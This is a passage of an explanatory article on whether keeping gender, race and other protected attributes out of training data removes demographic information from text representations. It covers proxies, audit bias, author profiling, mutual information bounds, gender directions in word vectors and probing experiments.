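# Whether withholding protected attributes from training removes demographic information from language representations

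## What it means to withhold a protected attribute

A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as gender, race or age, on which a decision should not depend. Companies that use machine learning to sort job applicants, borrowers or online comments often try to follow that rule by withholding the attribute, which means keeping it out of the model's training data. For example, a firm that wants a model to score CVs might gather ten years of applications and the hiring decisions that followed, check that the records have no field for gender, and train the model to predict who got the job.

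A firm that withholds gender from training can still end up with a model that marks women down. Amazon built something close to this from 2014 onwards, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Arab News, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). The company made 500 models that learned to weigh some 50,000 terms from past applicants' CVs, most of them from men. The models gave lower scores to CVs with the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two all-women's colleges. They favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which male engineers use more often. Amazon's staff neutralised the terms they had found but had no guarantee that the models would not pick up others, and the company disbanded the team by early 2017. The account rests on five anonymous sources and does not specify whether the models had a gender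 field, but all the penalties it lists were for words in the CVs.

### Four practices under one name

The weakest way to withhold a protected attribute is to supply no labels for it. A label is an answer attached to a training example, such as "hired" or "female", and most language models learn from text that has no labels describing its author. When researchers train a probe, a separate classifier that tries to predict gender from such a model's internal numbers, they are testing how well leaving out the labels hides gender.

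Dropping the data field is a more deliberate step, as when a bank deletes the column for sex and trains on income, address and repayment history. Most of the older research concerns this practice, since it dealt with tables of records. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) also left gender and other explicit demographic fields out of 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, because a working admissions model probably could not lawfully use those fields.

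To scrub a text, the developer deletes or neutralises explicit markers, the words that state or plainly show the attribute, such as a first name, a pronoun or a title. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) scrubbed German CVs that language models had written from real job-matching profiles, with only the applicant's name varying. They removed the block of personal data and every later mention of the name, changed "Beraterin" (a female consultant) to "Berater", and merged "Kaufmann" and "Kauffrau" into a single form. Some experiments on scrubbed text test whether a classifier can still tell the groups apart, while others test whether a decision model trained on such text treats the groups more alike. A good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

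Filtering and rebalancing change which documents are in the training data. A developer might remove pages with demeaning passages about a group, or adjust the mix so that female and male engineers appear about equally often. The attribute stays visible in the remaining text, but the contexts in which it appears change. The evidence on these methods comes mainly from large language models.

### How a text becomes a representation

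Before a classifier can use a text, some procedure must turn it into a representation, a vector (ordered list of numbers) on which the model bases its predictions. The older procedure counts words. Leininger and colleagues gave each CV one number per vocabulary word, tf × (log(N/df) + 1), where tf is how often the word occurs in that CV, N is the number of CVs and df is the number of CVs that contain the word. With 1,200 CVs, a word that occurs in all of them adds 1 per occurrence, and a word that occurs in only 12 adds about 5.6. Each number corresponds to a known word, so a researcher can see which words reveal a group.

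Current systems use an encoder, a neural network that splits the text into words and fragments of words, assigns each a vector, and passes the vectors through many layers, each of which adjusts every vector based on the others. "Nurse" near "he" gets a different vector from "nurse" near "she". A last step combines them into one vector for the whole text. Isley and colleagues ran each applicant's CV, essays, reference letters and transcripts through an OpenAI encoder and kept the first 250 numbers for each type of document, which gave roughly 1,000 numbers per applicant. None of those numbers alone represents gender, so nobody can remove gender by deleting one, the way a bank can delete a gender column from a table.

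Encoders learn in stages. In pretraining, a developer trains the network to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of general text, and information about whether a passage describes a man or a woman helps it predict pronouns. In fine-tuning, the developer continues the training on a smaller set of labelled examples for one task, such as CVs marked "hired" or "rejected". Some developers skip fine-tuning and fit a simple classifier to the pretrained encoder's vectors. A firm that removes protected attributes from its own CVs changes only the task data, so the encoder it downloads still comes with whatever associations it learned in pretraining.

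### Fairness through unawareness

The principle of withholding protected attributes is called fairness through unawareness. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) defines a predictor as satisfying it if the prediction process makes no explicit use of protected attributes. In symbols, Ŷ = f(X \ X′), where X is everything on record about a person, X′ is the protected part and Ŷ is the prediction.

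Withholding protected attributes appeals to people outside computer science. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), members of the public wrote their own fairness criteria. Twelve participants produced 18 criteria about procedure, 10 of which required developers to leave certain features out of training. One participant wanted to exclude gender, foreign-worker status, and whether the person had a telephone.

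Blind orchestra auditions are the famous precedent for withholding a protected attribute. Most major American orchestras began putting a screen between player and jury in preliminary rounds between the early 1970s and the late 1980s. Goldin and Rouse (2000), in *Orchestrating Impartiality*, used orchestra rosters and audition records, including musicians who appeared in more than one audition, to estimate that the switch explained about a third of the rise in women's share of new hires. They also acknowledged that some estimates had large standard errors and that one effect persistently ran the other way. According to The Jakarta Post's *Can blind auditions help women succeed* (2019), the statistician Andrew Gelman later objected that he could not work out how they had reached their much-quoted 50% figure, and Goldin answered that it came from a subset of the cases. The study also describes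 a problem that bears directly on machine learning, which is that footsteps could reveal a player's sex despite the screen. Some orchestras rolled out a carpet to prevent this. Where there was no carpet, the personnel manager might ask a woman to take off her shoes and make the footsteps himself.

Anonymous job applications have a more mixed record. Rinne (2025), in *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, reviews trials in five European countries, Canada and Australia and concludes that the approach can lower some barriers, with important cautions. A Dutch study followed more than 7,000 applicants from 2015 to 2018. Beforehand, applicants without a migration background had been twice as likely to get an interview as those with one, and Radboud University reports convincing signs that anonymous and, later, standardised forms helped. In France, however, the public employment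 service randomly gave volunteering firms either anonymous or named CVs, and Behaghel, Crapon and Le Barbanchon, in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Resumes*, found that firms with anonymous CVs became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates. They attribute this partly to which firms volunteered and partly to recruiters not knowing a candidate's background, which might have led them to give less weight to a weak point in the CV.

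US law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which a decision uses the protected attribute, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking process produces unequal outcomes. Sharma (2026), who works at the lending company Upstart, describes blindness in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* as the usual way to limit the risk of disparate treatment. US rules also require creditors to be fair without collecting or using an applicant's race, religion or sex, as Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*. Cofone, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, calls it a paradox that a developer must ignore the attribute to avoid liability for disparate treatment and consider it to avoid liability for disparate impact.

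### The old objection

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, showed formally that removing all the discriminatory attributes is not enough when other background knowledge is available, and tested their results on a German credit dataset. Their model case was redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, called the removal of protected attributes "fairness through blindness" and explained that it can fail because of redundant encoding. A long record of someone's online activity, for example, can contain group membership many times over, in forms that nobody has noticed. They argued that deleting the Facebook fields for sex and "interested in" would almost surely not hide a man's homosexuality, since an informal study had predicted it from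 the preferences of his male friends.

A proxy is a feature or combination of features that predicts the protected attribute without naming it. Some proxies are useful for legitimate reasons, which makes them hard to rule out. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) gives the example of Evolv, a firm that predicted which employees would quit. Distance between home and workplace was among its best predictors, but it also tracks race because American neighbourhoods are segregated. Evolv dropped the feature, though other companies kept it. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) makes the fuller legal argument that US employment law may well permit such features as long as they predict performance.

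Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measure how strong the proxies in a dataset are by training a classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the remaining features and computing its AUC. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Because AUC is an average, it can miss proxies that affect few people. Sharma points out that a feature may reveal little about a group overall and still identify a few of its members with certainty. For example, "women's chess club captain" appears on very few women's CVs and almost no men's.

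Besides leaving proxies in place, withholding a protected attribute does not correct biased labels. A model trained on past decisions learns its standard of merit from them, so if recruiters undervalued women, the labels will still reflect that after the gender column is deleted. Researchers call this label bias. *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (2026) argues that excluding sensitive attributes can reduce fairness as well as accuracy. Suppose a two-year career gap predicts poor performance among men but not among women. A model without access to gender has to give the gap the same weight for everybody. However, Isley and colleagues cite a proof by Zanger-Tishler and others that, when labels are biased, removing features can bring predictions closer to the true quality that nobody recorded. Whether withholding helps therefore depends on what is wrong with the data.

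### Measuring the difference between groups

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 40 of the men and 60 of the women are qualified. A model selects 30 men and 30 women, all of them qualified. This satisfies demographic parity, which requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups, because the model selects 30% of each group. The true positive rate is the share of truly positive cases that a classifier labels positive, which here means the share of qualified applicants the model selects. It is 75% for men (30 of 40) and 50% for women (30 of 60), a gap of 25 percentage points against women. If the model had selected 45 qualified women instead, the true positive rates would have been equal, but demographic parity would have failed, with 30% of men and 45% of women selected.

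Both measures have known weaknesses. Dwork and colleagues show that a company could satisfy demographic parity while deliberately picking unqualified members of a group to give that group a bad track record. Calculating the true positive rate requires knowing who is qualified, and in hiring the only record of that is often the decisions suspected of bias.

Audit bias is the average change in a model's output when only the signals of group membership in the input change, so it avoids comparing different people. Isley and colleagues write it as E[h(T(X, m)) − h(T(X, f))], where h is the model, X is an application, and T(X, m) and T(X, f) are the same application rewritten to look male or female. If the male versions average 3.4 stars and the female versions 3.1, the audit bias is 0.3 stars in men's favour. The method comes from experiments in which economists sent employers identical applications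 under names that suggested a Black or a White applicant.

An audit that swaps only names and pronouns can measure zero bias in a model that still favours men by rewarding the word "executed". The wording of the test matters too. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five language models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only in the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests, yet the advantage of being listed first was as large as any demographic effect they measured.

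### Recoverable, used, unfair

People often conflate three questions when they discuss withholding a protected attribute: whether the attribute can be recovered from the representation, whether the model uses it, and whether that use makes the model's decisions unfair.

On the admissions data of Isley and colleagues, a simple regression on the applicants' vectors predicted their gender with an AUC of 99.6%, even though the inputs had no gender field.

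Whether a model uses gender is a separate question from whether its representations encode it. For a linear model, the audit bias is the average change that the gender swap causes in each number of the vector, multiplied by that number's weight and summed. If the swap changes one number by 0.5 and the model gives that number a weight of zero, the score doesn't change, even if a probe could easily read gender there. With a weight of 2, the score changes by a full point. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent* (2026) compared tests of models' outputs with what the models encode internally, and concluded that behavioural tests underestimate the demographic associations that models encode. The admissions model did use gender. Trained on the real admissions scores, which run from 4 to 20, it rated the male version of an application 0.64 points below the female version, give or take 0.56.

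The admissions officers seem to have been even-handed, since the scores showed no significant gender gap once Isley and colleagues adjusted for several hundred criteria that the officers cared about. The researchers think the vectors missed some qualities that the officers valued and that women had more often, perhaps public service, so gender served as a proxy for them. That would be unfair to a man with a long record of public service, who would lose points anyway. They suggest that Amazon's penalty on "women's" could have arisen in a similar way, from CV data that left out job-relevant facts correlated with gender. Most people blame prejudiced hiring in the past. If the old decisions were biased, the remedy is better labels, and if they were not, it is better inputs.

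## Why ordinary text reveals who wrote it or whom it describes

Deleting the gender field and every "he" and "she" removes explicit statements of a person's gender from a text. But many of the thousands of ordinary words that remain are slightly more common in texts by or about one group than the other. Because of this redundant encoding, which Dwork and colleagues warned about, deleting a few of the telltale words removes little of the gender information available to a model.

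Redundancy also makes a popular fairness check unreliable. Some developers add the protected attribute to a model and conclude that the model is fair if the attribute's weight is not statistically significant. *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) points out that this test shows only that the attribute adds nothing once all the other features are in the model. The same result is expected if those features already reveal the attribute.

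### How weak cues add up

Suppose a classifier has to guess from the cues x₁ to xₙ whether a woman or a man wrote a text. Bayes' rule gives the odds, and taking logarithms turns the calculation into a sum:

log [P(woman | x₁…xₙ) / P(man | x₁…xₙ)] = log [P(woman) / P(man)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | woman) / P(xᵢ | man)]

The first term on the right is the log-odds before the classifier processes any text. Each cue adds a positive number if it is more common among women and a negative number if it is more common among men. The sum is exact only if the cues are independent within each group. Among women, for example, the presence of one cue must not change the probability of another.

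Burger, Henderson and colleagues (2011), in *Discriminating Gender on Twitter*, collected the tweets of about 184,000 users, 55% of them women, and took each user's gender from a blog profile the user had linked to. Women made up 60.1% of users whose tweets contained an exclamation mark, 63.7% of those whose tweets contained "my", and 70.5% of those whose tweets contained "haha". The log-odds that a user is a woman start at 0.20 (the natural logarithm of 55/45), and the three cues add 0.21, 0.36 and 0.67. The total of 1.44 means odds of about 4.2 to 1, or an 81% chance, that a user with all three cues is a woman. If the user's tweets also contain the fragment "Googl", which points to a man, the total drops by 0.97 and the chance falls to 62%.

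Many weak cues can together identify a group reliably. Suppose, as a simplification, that each cue has two possible values, is independent of the others, and points to the right group 55% of the time. A majority vote of 25 such cues is right about 69% of the time, a vote of 101 about 84%, and a vote of 1,001 more than 99.9%. The vote improves because the expected lead of right cues over wrong ones grows in proportion to the number of cues, while the random scatter around that lead grows only with its square root. With 25 cues the expected lead is 2.5 and the typical scatter is 5, and with 101 cues both are about 10. Accuracy therefore falls slowly as cues are deleted. Removing 50 of the 101 still leaves a vote that is right 76% of the time, and in practice too many words correlate with gender for anyone to delete them all.

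Real cues are correlated, which weakens the result a lot. People who write "haha" also tend to write exclamation marks, so the second cue partly repeats the first. If every pair of cues has a correlation of ρ, then n cues carry roughly as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of just 0.1, 101 cues are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and the majority vote is right about 62% of the time instead of 84%. Adding more cues of the same sort would never raise its accuracy above about 63%.

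An experiment by Burger and colleagues shows the same effect in human judges. They paid people online to read all of a user's tweets and guess the user's gender, with five people judging each user. Individual guesses were right 60.4% of the time, and the majority of five was right 65.7% of the time. If the five had made mistakes independently, the majority would have been right about 69% of the time. It probably fell short because all five read the same tweets, so a misleading tweet could mislead several of them at once.

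### The kinds of cue

Because similar cues repeat each other, a classifier gains most from cues of different kinds, and ordinary text has plenty.

Words about family and the body are among the most obvious clues to gender. Of the Twitter users who mentioned "hair", 74.9% were women. Burger and colleagues found outright statements such as "mother to 3 boys" in only 15% of the 1,000 profiles they checked by hand. *Active Fairness Instead of Unawareness* (2020) notes that in languages with grammatical gender, noun and adjective endings can also reveal an applicant's gender.

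CVs list clubs, schools and hobbies, such as the women's chess club and the all-women's colleges that Amazon's models marked down. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) measured how such details accumulate. They had a language model write 100 CVs without names for real jobs in Singapore, then added lines about languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a gender and one of four ethnicities. They asked Gemini 3 Flash to guess both and scored it with F1, a measure that reaches 1 when a model finds every member of each group and mislabels nobody.

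| Details in the CV | F1 for gender |
|---|---|
| None | 0.472 |
| Languages | 0.474 |
| Languages and activities | 0.774 |
| The above and volunteering | 0.861 |
| The above and hobbies | 0.980 |

The languages line alone raised the F1 for predicting ethnicity from 0.130 to about 0.97, whereas predicting gender took several weaker cues. Tan and colleagues chose their details from stereotypes, such as building custom PCs for men and baking pastries for women, so both attributes would usually be harder to infer from a real CV.

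The topics people write about also give clues to their demographics. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 10,000 Twitter posts by 1,000 people who had reported their age, gender, race and other characteristics in a survey. News and social issues made up 15.3% of the posts by people aged 18 to 24 and 48.7% of the posts by people aged 65 and over. By Bayes' rule, one such post multiplies the odds that its author is from the older group rather than the younger by about 3.2, although the younger group had only 16 people. In professional writing, specialisms are a similar clue. A CV about midwifery is much more likely to be a woman's than one about orthopaedic surgery.

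Dialect and spelling can be much stronger cues. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, studied African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users, looked up the census area from which each user tweeted (usually 600 to 3,000 residents), and fitted a statistical model that learned a separate vocabulary for each of four racial and ethnic groups. The spelling "iont" (I don't) was 931 times as likely in the vocabulary that the model tied to African American areas as in the rest, and "talmbout" (talking about) was 810 times as likely. Constructions like "I be tripping" were about 12 times as common in tweets by the users closest to that vocabulary as in tweets by the users closest to the white one. If the figure for "iont" held for people as well as for vocabularies,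 the word would outweigh 34 of the 55% cues. But it is a cue to a dialect, and Blodgett and colleagues stress that some African Americans do not speak African American English and that some of its speakers are not African American. They also had data only on the make-up of users' neighbourhoods, so they did not know each user's race.

Style is the hardest kind of cue to spot, and it changes direction from one kind of text to another. *It's How You Ask* (2026) draws on linguistic research in which women use "we" and "our" more and men use "I" and "my" more, though it adds that neither pattern is exclusive to one gender. On Twitter, however, "my" was associated with women. A classifier learns the direction from its examples, so it needs no theory of why the direction changes.

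Style can also mislead. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, showed six language models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked which was by a 17-year-old male, which by a 28-year-old woman and which by a 45-year-old man. The 17-year-old had written formally. Claude Fable 5 matched 94% of the answers correctly, but three of the models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing and attributed the teenager's answer to an adult in 81% to 90% of trials. When Lee asked for an age without giving the options, even the best model was right about the teenager only a third of the time. Three texts are too few to estimate how often such mistakes happen, but they illustrate that a cue that is right on average can be wrong about a particular person.

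### The author and the person described

A text can reveal attributes of its author, of the person it describes, or of both. These are usually the same person in a tweet and almost always in a CV, but they differ in a reference letter. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) covers 8,992 letters for applicants to an American training programme in anaesthesiology, 31% of whom were women. The punctuation and sentence structure in these letters are the referee's, so the cues to the applicant's gender come from what the referee chose to mention and how.

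The words that reveal gender depend on whether a developer is concerned with the author or the person described. Pronouns and titles almost always reveal the gender of the person described, so deleting them removes a lot of that information. They reveal much less about the author, who mostly writes "I". But words about the people described can also be evidence of the author's gender, since men and women tend to write about different subjects. In British fiction, women used "she" 139 times per 10,000 words and men 67 times, so a novel full of female characters is some evidence that a woman wrote it.

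### What author profiling established

The figures for "she" come from author profiling, which predicts writers' characteristics from their texts. In *Automatically Categorizing Written Texts by Author Gender*, Koppel, Argamon and Shimoni (2002) tested whether a classifier that ignores topic could still detect an author's gender in formal writing. They used 566 books and other documents from the British National Corpus, averaging about 34,000 words, with equal numbers by men and women in each genre. They counted only topic-free features, namely 405 function words such as "the" and "with", and common sequences of parts of speech.

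The classifier correctly identified the author's gender in 77.3% of all the documents, where chance was 50%. When Koppel and colleagues trained and tested on fiction alone, accuracy was 79.5%, and on non-fiction alone it was 82.6%. With only the 16 most useful of the 1,081 features, accuracy was still 76.8% for fiction and 79.1% for non-fiction. Women wrote 56 of the 58 documents that used "the" unusually rarely and "herself" unusually often.

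In the study, naive Bayes, which adds up log-odds as though all the cues were independent, reached only 64.4% accuracy on fiction and 60.9% on non-fiction. The better classifier learned the cues' weights jointly, so it could use patterns such as women using "for" and "with" more than men but most other prepositions equally often. Correlation between cues thus makes simple counting less accurate, but a method that accounts for it can recover much of the loss.

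But a classifier trained on fiction did barely better than chance on non-fiction, and vice versa. Male novelists used "the" much more than female novelists, while in non-fiction men and women used it about equally.

Burger and colleagues predicted gender from short, informal text on Twitter. Always guessing "woman" would have been right for 54.9% of their users. Their classifier was right 67.8% of the time from a single tweet and 75.5% from all of a user's tweets (22 on average). Adding the full name, screen name and profile description raised accuracy to 92.0%. The full name alone gave 89.1%, so removing names is worth doing, even though the remaining text still reveals a good deal about gender. Fewer than 5% of the human judges who rated at least 100 users did better than the tweet classifier.

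Later work compared methods more fairly by giving every team the same data. In PAN's *Author Profiling 2017* (2017), a competition to predict gender from Twitter feeds, the best accuracy was 82.3% for English and 87.0% for Portuguese, with chance at 50%. Counting the 1,000 most common words gave 70.8% for English. In the previous year's competition, described in *Overview of the 4th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2016* (Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, 2016), teams trained their systems on Twitter and were tested on other social media, blogs, essays and reviews. Accuracy was lower than is normal when the training and test texts share a genre.

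Classifiers can also detect demographic traits in text without being trained to do so. Wyss and Overdorf (2025), in *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media*, trained a classifier to identify the individual who wrote a text, then removed the true author from the candidates. The classifier tended to choose someone who shared demographic traits with the true author, such as generation.

The most recent test suggests that it has always been hard to infer a writer's demographics from a single post. Alongside their main experiment, Pagan and colleagues asked three companies' language models to infer writers' characteristics from individual posts, which averaged 92 characters. Two of the models declined for at least three-quarters of the posts. Claude answered most of them and got gender right 69% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common gender. Burger and colleagues achieved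 about the same accuracy with one tweet in 2011. The samples differ, and Claude had no labelled examples to learn from, but it looks as though the length of the text matters more here than the model's power. Claude's accuracy for race was 79%, the same as labelling everybody White, and it correctly identified only 17% of the Black writers.

These cues can lead to unequal outcomes even when models guess demographics poorly. When the same researchers asked the models to pick the best 10 posts out of 100, showing them only the text, Black authors' share of the selected posts was 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points lower than their share of the rejected ones. The models tended to pick long posts about news, which some groups write more of than others, so the outcome could be unequal without the models identifying anyone.

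### The information argument

All the classifiers that Koppel, Burger and the PAN teams built had learned from gender labels. A developer who withholds the labels takes away that means of learning, but doesn't change the texts. Information theory makes this precise. The mutual information between an attribute A and a text T is

I(A; T) = Σ P(a, t) log₂ [P(a, t) / (P(a) P(t))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of attribute values and texts. It measures, in bits, how much a reader's uncertainty about A falls on average when they see T. If half the people in a dataset are women, gender is worth one bit, and a cue that is right 55% of the time supplies 0.007 bits. Even strong cues are small on this scale. Of the 13.4 million tweet features that Burger and colleagues extracted, the one with the most mutual information with gender was the exclamation mark, at 0.017, which is less than 3% of what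 it would take to settle the matter.

I(A; T) depends only on how attributes and texts occur together, so withholding attribute labels from training cannot change it. Dropping a gender column removes the information the column added but leaves the information in the text unchanged. Only changing the text, as scrubbing does, can lower I(A; T).

The data processing inequality extends the argument to representations. A trained encoder computes its vector R from the text alone, so once you know the text, the vector tells you nothing more about the person: I(A; R | T) = 0. The mutual information between A and the pair (T, R) can be split up in two ways:

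I(A; T) + I(A; R | T) = I(A; R) + I(A; T | R)

The second term on the left is zero, and the last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T). The representation contains at most as much information about the attribute as the text does. It contains exactly as much if no two texts get the same vector, which is realistic when the vector has hundreds of high-precision numbers.

The inequality applies to the best possible predictor, and a real probe may do much worse. A probe trained on an encoder's vectors can even beat a classifier trained on the words themselves, because the encoder may have learned in pretraining that a certain college admits only women. That knowledge makes the information in the CV easier to use but adds no information about the applicant.

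The inequality limits how much information about gender a representation can hold, but it doesn't guarantee that the representation holds any. Ordinary training adjusts the encoder to reduce errors on a task, such as predicting the next word or who got the job, and nothing in that objective penalises keeping gender. Some of the information may still disappear because the task has no use for it. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained one network to predict whether a tweet's author was Black or White, using labels derived from the dialect data of Blodgett and colleagues, and it was right 83.9% of the time. They trained another only to tell positive tweets from negative ones, and a probe on its vectors predicted race correctly 64.5% of the time, where chance was 50%. Training on sentiment therefore removed some of the information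 about race without being designed to, but not all of it.

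## What is found inside models trained without demographic labels

Models much simpler than Elazar and Goldberg's sentiment network also encode attributes that nobody labelled. The clearest example is word vectors, which are lists of numbers that each represent one word and can be trained without any labels.

### A gender direction in word vectors

Training adjusts each word's vector to help predict the words near it in a large body of text, so words with similar neighbours end up with similar vectors. "She" and "he" have mostly the same neighbours, so their vectors lie close together. But "husband" and "pregnant" appear more often near "she", and "wife" and "beard" more often near "he". Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" leaves roughly that difference. Any other word that shares more neighbours with "she" than with "he" will have a vector that leans in the direction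 of this difference, even a word like "nurse" that has no gender by definition.

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, measured the gender lean of words in a popular set of word vectors of 300 numbers each, trained on Google News articles. They took ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John", and computed the difference between the two vectors in each pair. The ten differences were not parallel, partly because some words have several uses ("man" is also a verb), so they ran a principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction, g, accounted for most of the variation, far more than the top direction did for ten random vectors. A word's gender lean is the dot product of its vector with g, and it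 runs from −1 to 1.

In word vectors trained on newspaper text, homemaker, nurse and receptionist were among the occupations closest to the "she" end of a line from "he" to "she", while maestro, skipper and protégé were among those closest to the "he" end. The order of occupations had a correlation of 0.51 with American crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each job was. It had a correlation of 0.81 with the order from vectors trained by another method on web pages, so the pattern doesn't depend on one newspaper corpus. Most of the associations with gender were small. Their average size across 327 occupations was 0.08, compared with about 0.05 for a random direction in 300 dimensions.

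In word vectors, which depend on all of a word's neighbours, "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male", even though "male nurse" is several times more common in print than "female nurse". Writers tend to mention gender when it is unexpected, so counting only adjacent words would wrongly make "nurse" more masculine than "quarterback".

Gender also affects the distances between words that have nothing to do with gender. To measure this, Bolukbasi and colleagues split each word vector w into the part that lies along g and the remainder, w⊥, and calculated

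β(w, v) = [w·v − (w⊥·v⊥) / (‖w⊥‖ ‖v⊥‖)] / (w·v),

which is the share of the similarity between two words that disappears when the gender part does. If two words have a similarity of 0.30, and 0.10 without the gender part, the share is two-thirds. That is about the figure for "softball" and "receptionist" (67%), while for "softball" and "bookkeeper" it is 20%. A developer who deletes "she" from a CV but leaves "softball" and "receptionist" in it has therefore left some of the same signal behind.

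### Why predicting missing words teaches gender

Word vectors pick up gender as a by-product, but gender information directly reduces an encoder's pretraining loss. Suppose the network has to fill the gap in "The surgeon washed ___ hands", and "her" and "his" are equally likely. With no information about the surgeon's gender, its average loss is 1 bit. If it can work out the right pronoun nine times in ten, and assigns its choice a 90% probability, its average loss is about 0.47 bits. Any cue that correlates with gender can reduce the loss, such as a first name, the words "my mother" two sentences earlier, or a softball team. Training strengthens the connections that carry these cues to the gap, so the network learns to link identity words with the words that usually accompany them, even though no passage is labeled as being about a man or a woman.

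*Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) tracked gender information during the training of BERT, an encoder that learns by filling in missing words. At each of a series of saved training stages, the researchers trained a new classifier to separate male from female in BERT's vectors. A linear classifier could do this early in training, and the separation then stayed stable, though it worked better for the male class than the female one. The information was spread over several of the numbers in the vectors, with no single "gender unit", which is consistent with a gender direction because a direction can combine many numbers. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) found that a large language model's vectors for first names in Wikipedia sentences also effectively indicate the gender stereotypically associated with each name.

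### How a probe works

Nobody can tell a writer's gender by looking at a list of 300 numbers, so researchers train a probe to do it. The procedure has six steps:

1. Freeze the encoder, so that nothing in the test can change it.
2. Run each text through the encoder and store the resulting vector.
3. Find out the attribute of each person from another source, such as a survey answer or a public profile.
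4. Divide the people into two groups, keeping all of one person's texts in the same group.
5. Train the probe on the first group's vectors and attributes. The probe has no access to the texts or to the encoder.
6. Use the probe to predict the attribute for the second group, and compare its accuracy with chance.

The simplest probe is linear and computes P(woman | h) = σ(w·h + b), where h is the text's vector, w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Other probes are small neural networks that can also detect combinations of numbers.

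The attribute labels are used only at step 3, after the encoder has been trained, so a probe can score highly even if the developer never used a demographic label. Elazar and Goldberg call an attribute leaked if a probe can predict it better than chance, and guarded if nobody can train such a probe. Leakage is much easier to demonstrate than guarding, because one successful probe is enough, while a better probe might succeed where one has failed.

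### Sentiment, mentions and race

Elazar and Goldberg trained their encoders on two tasks with no inherent connection to race, gender or age. For the sentiment task, they labeled tweets by their happy or sad emojis and then deleted the emojis. For the mention task, they deleted user names from the tweets, and the encoder had to predict whether each tweet had addressed another user. The race data came from the dialect corpus of Blodgett and colleagues. The gender and age data came from 436 Twitter users, with up to 1,000 tweets each. Annotators had looked up the users' gender and age on LinkedIn.

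The encoder was a small network that read each tweet one word at a time, updating a list of 300 numbers after each word. It started from random word vectors and had no pretraining, so anything it contained about race came from 166,000 tweets and their sentiment or mention labels. The researchers balanced the data so that, for example, half of the positive tweets and half of the negative ones came from each group. A random guess at race would therefore be right 50% of the time, and knowing race would not help predict sentiment.

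| Attribute | Network trained to predict the attribute | Encoder's own task | Probe, balanced data | Probe, unbalanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 83.9% | Sentiment | 64.5% | 73.5% |
| Race | 83.9% | Mention | 71.5% | 73.8% |
| Gender | 67.7% | Mention | 60.1% | 64.0% |
| Age | 64.8% | Mention | 59.4% | 59.7% |

The second column shows roughly how much demographic information a network of this size could extract from the tweets when it was trained with the labels. Encoders trained without the labels kept between two-fifths and two-thirds of that information, measured from the 50% baseline. They kept more of the race information after mention training than after sentiment training.

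For the unbalanced data, the researchers imitated what they expect in real records, such as CVs in which women are rare among the managers. They kept the two sentiments equally common but had one group supply 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones, so that group helped predict sentiment. The probe's accuracy for race rose from 64.5% to 73.5%, and the encoder's accuracy for sentiment rose from 67.4% to 79.5%. The probe's accuracy for age hardly changed. An encoder can thus learn to represent an attribute more strongly, without having a label for it, when the training labels are correlated with that attribute. A company's past hiring decisions are likely to be unbalanced in this way.

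Elazar and Goldberg also probed DeepMoji, a public encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict which of 64 emojis a writer had used. Probes on its vectors predicted race correctly 84.7% of the time, gender 67.2% and age 67.1%. These accuracies are about as high as those of networks trained on each attribute directly, and slightly higher for race and age. Elazar and Goldberg were not surprised, since people of different ages and backgrounds use some emojis differently.

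Blodgett and colleagues inferred the race labels partly from the words in the tweets, and Elazar and Goldberg kept only tweets with labels inferred with at least 80% confidence. They call this an extreme case, in which the way the data was built makes the language very predictive of the attribute. The race probes were therefore detecting dialect, and race itself would be harder to recover.

### Barrett's reply

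Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), including Elazar, reran the mention experiments with the original code and raised a serious objection to the gender and age results. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* distinguishes three reasons why a probe might succeed. Some patterns, such as the phrase "as a mother", indicate gender in almost any text. Others hold only in one kind of text, as when "bling" suggests one age group in reviews of jewellery and another in reviews of films. The remaining patterns are accidents of a finite sample and have nothing to do with the attribute.

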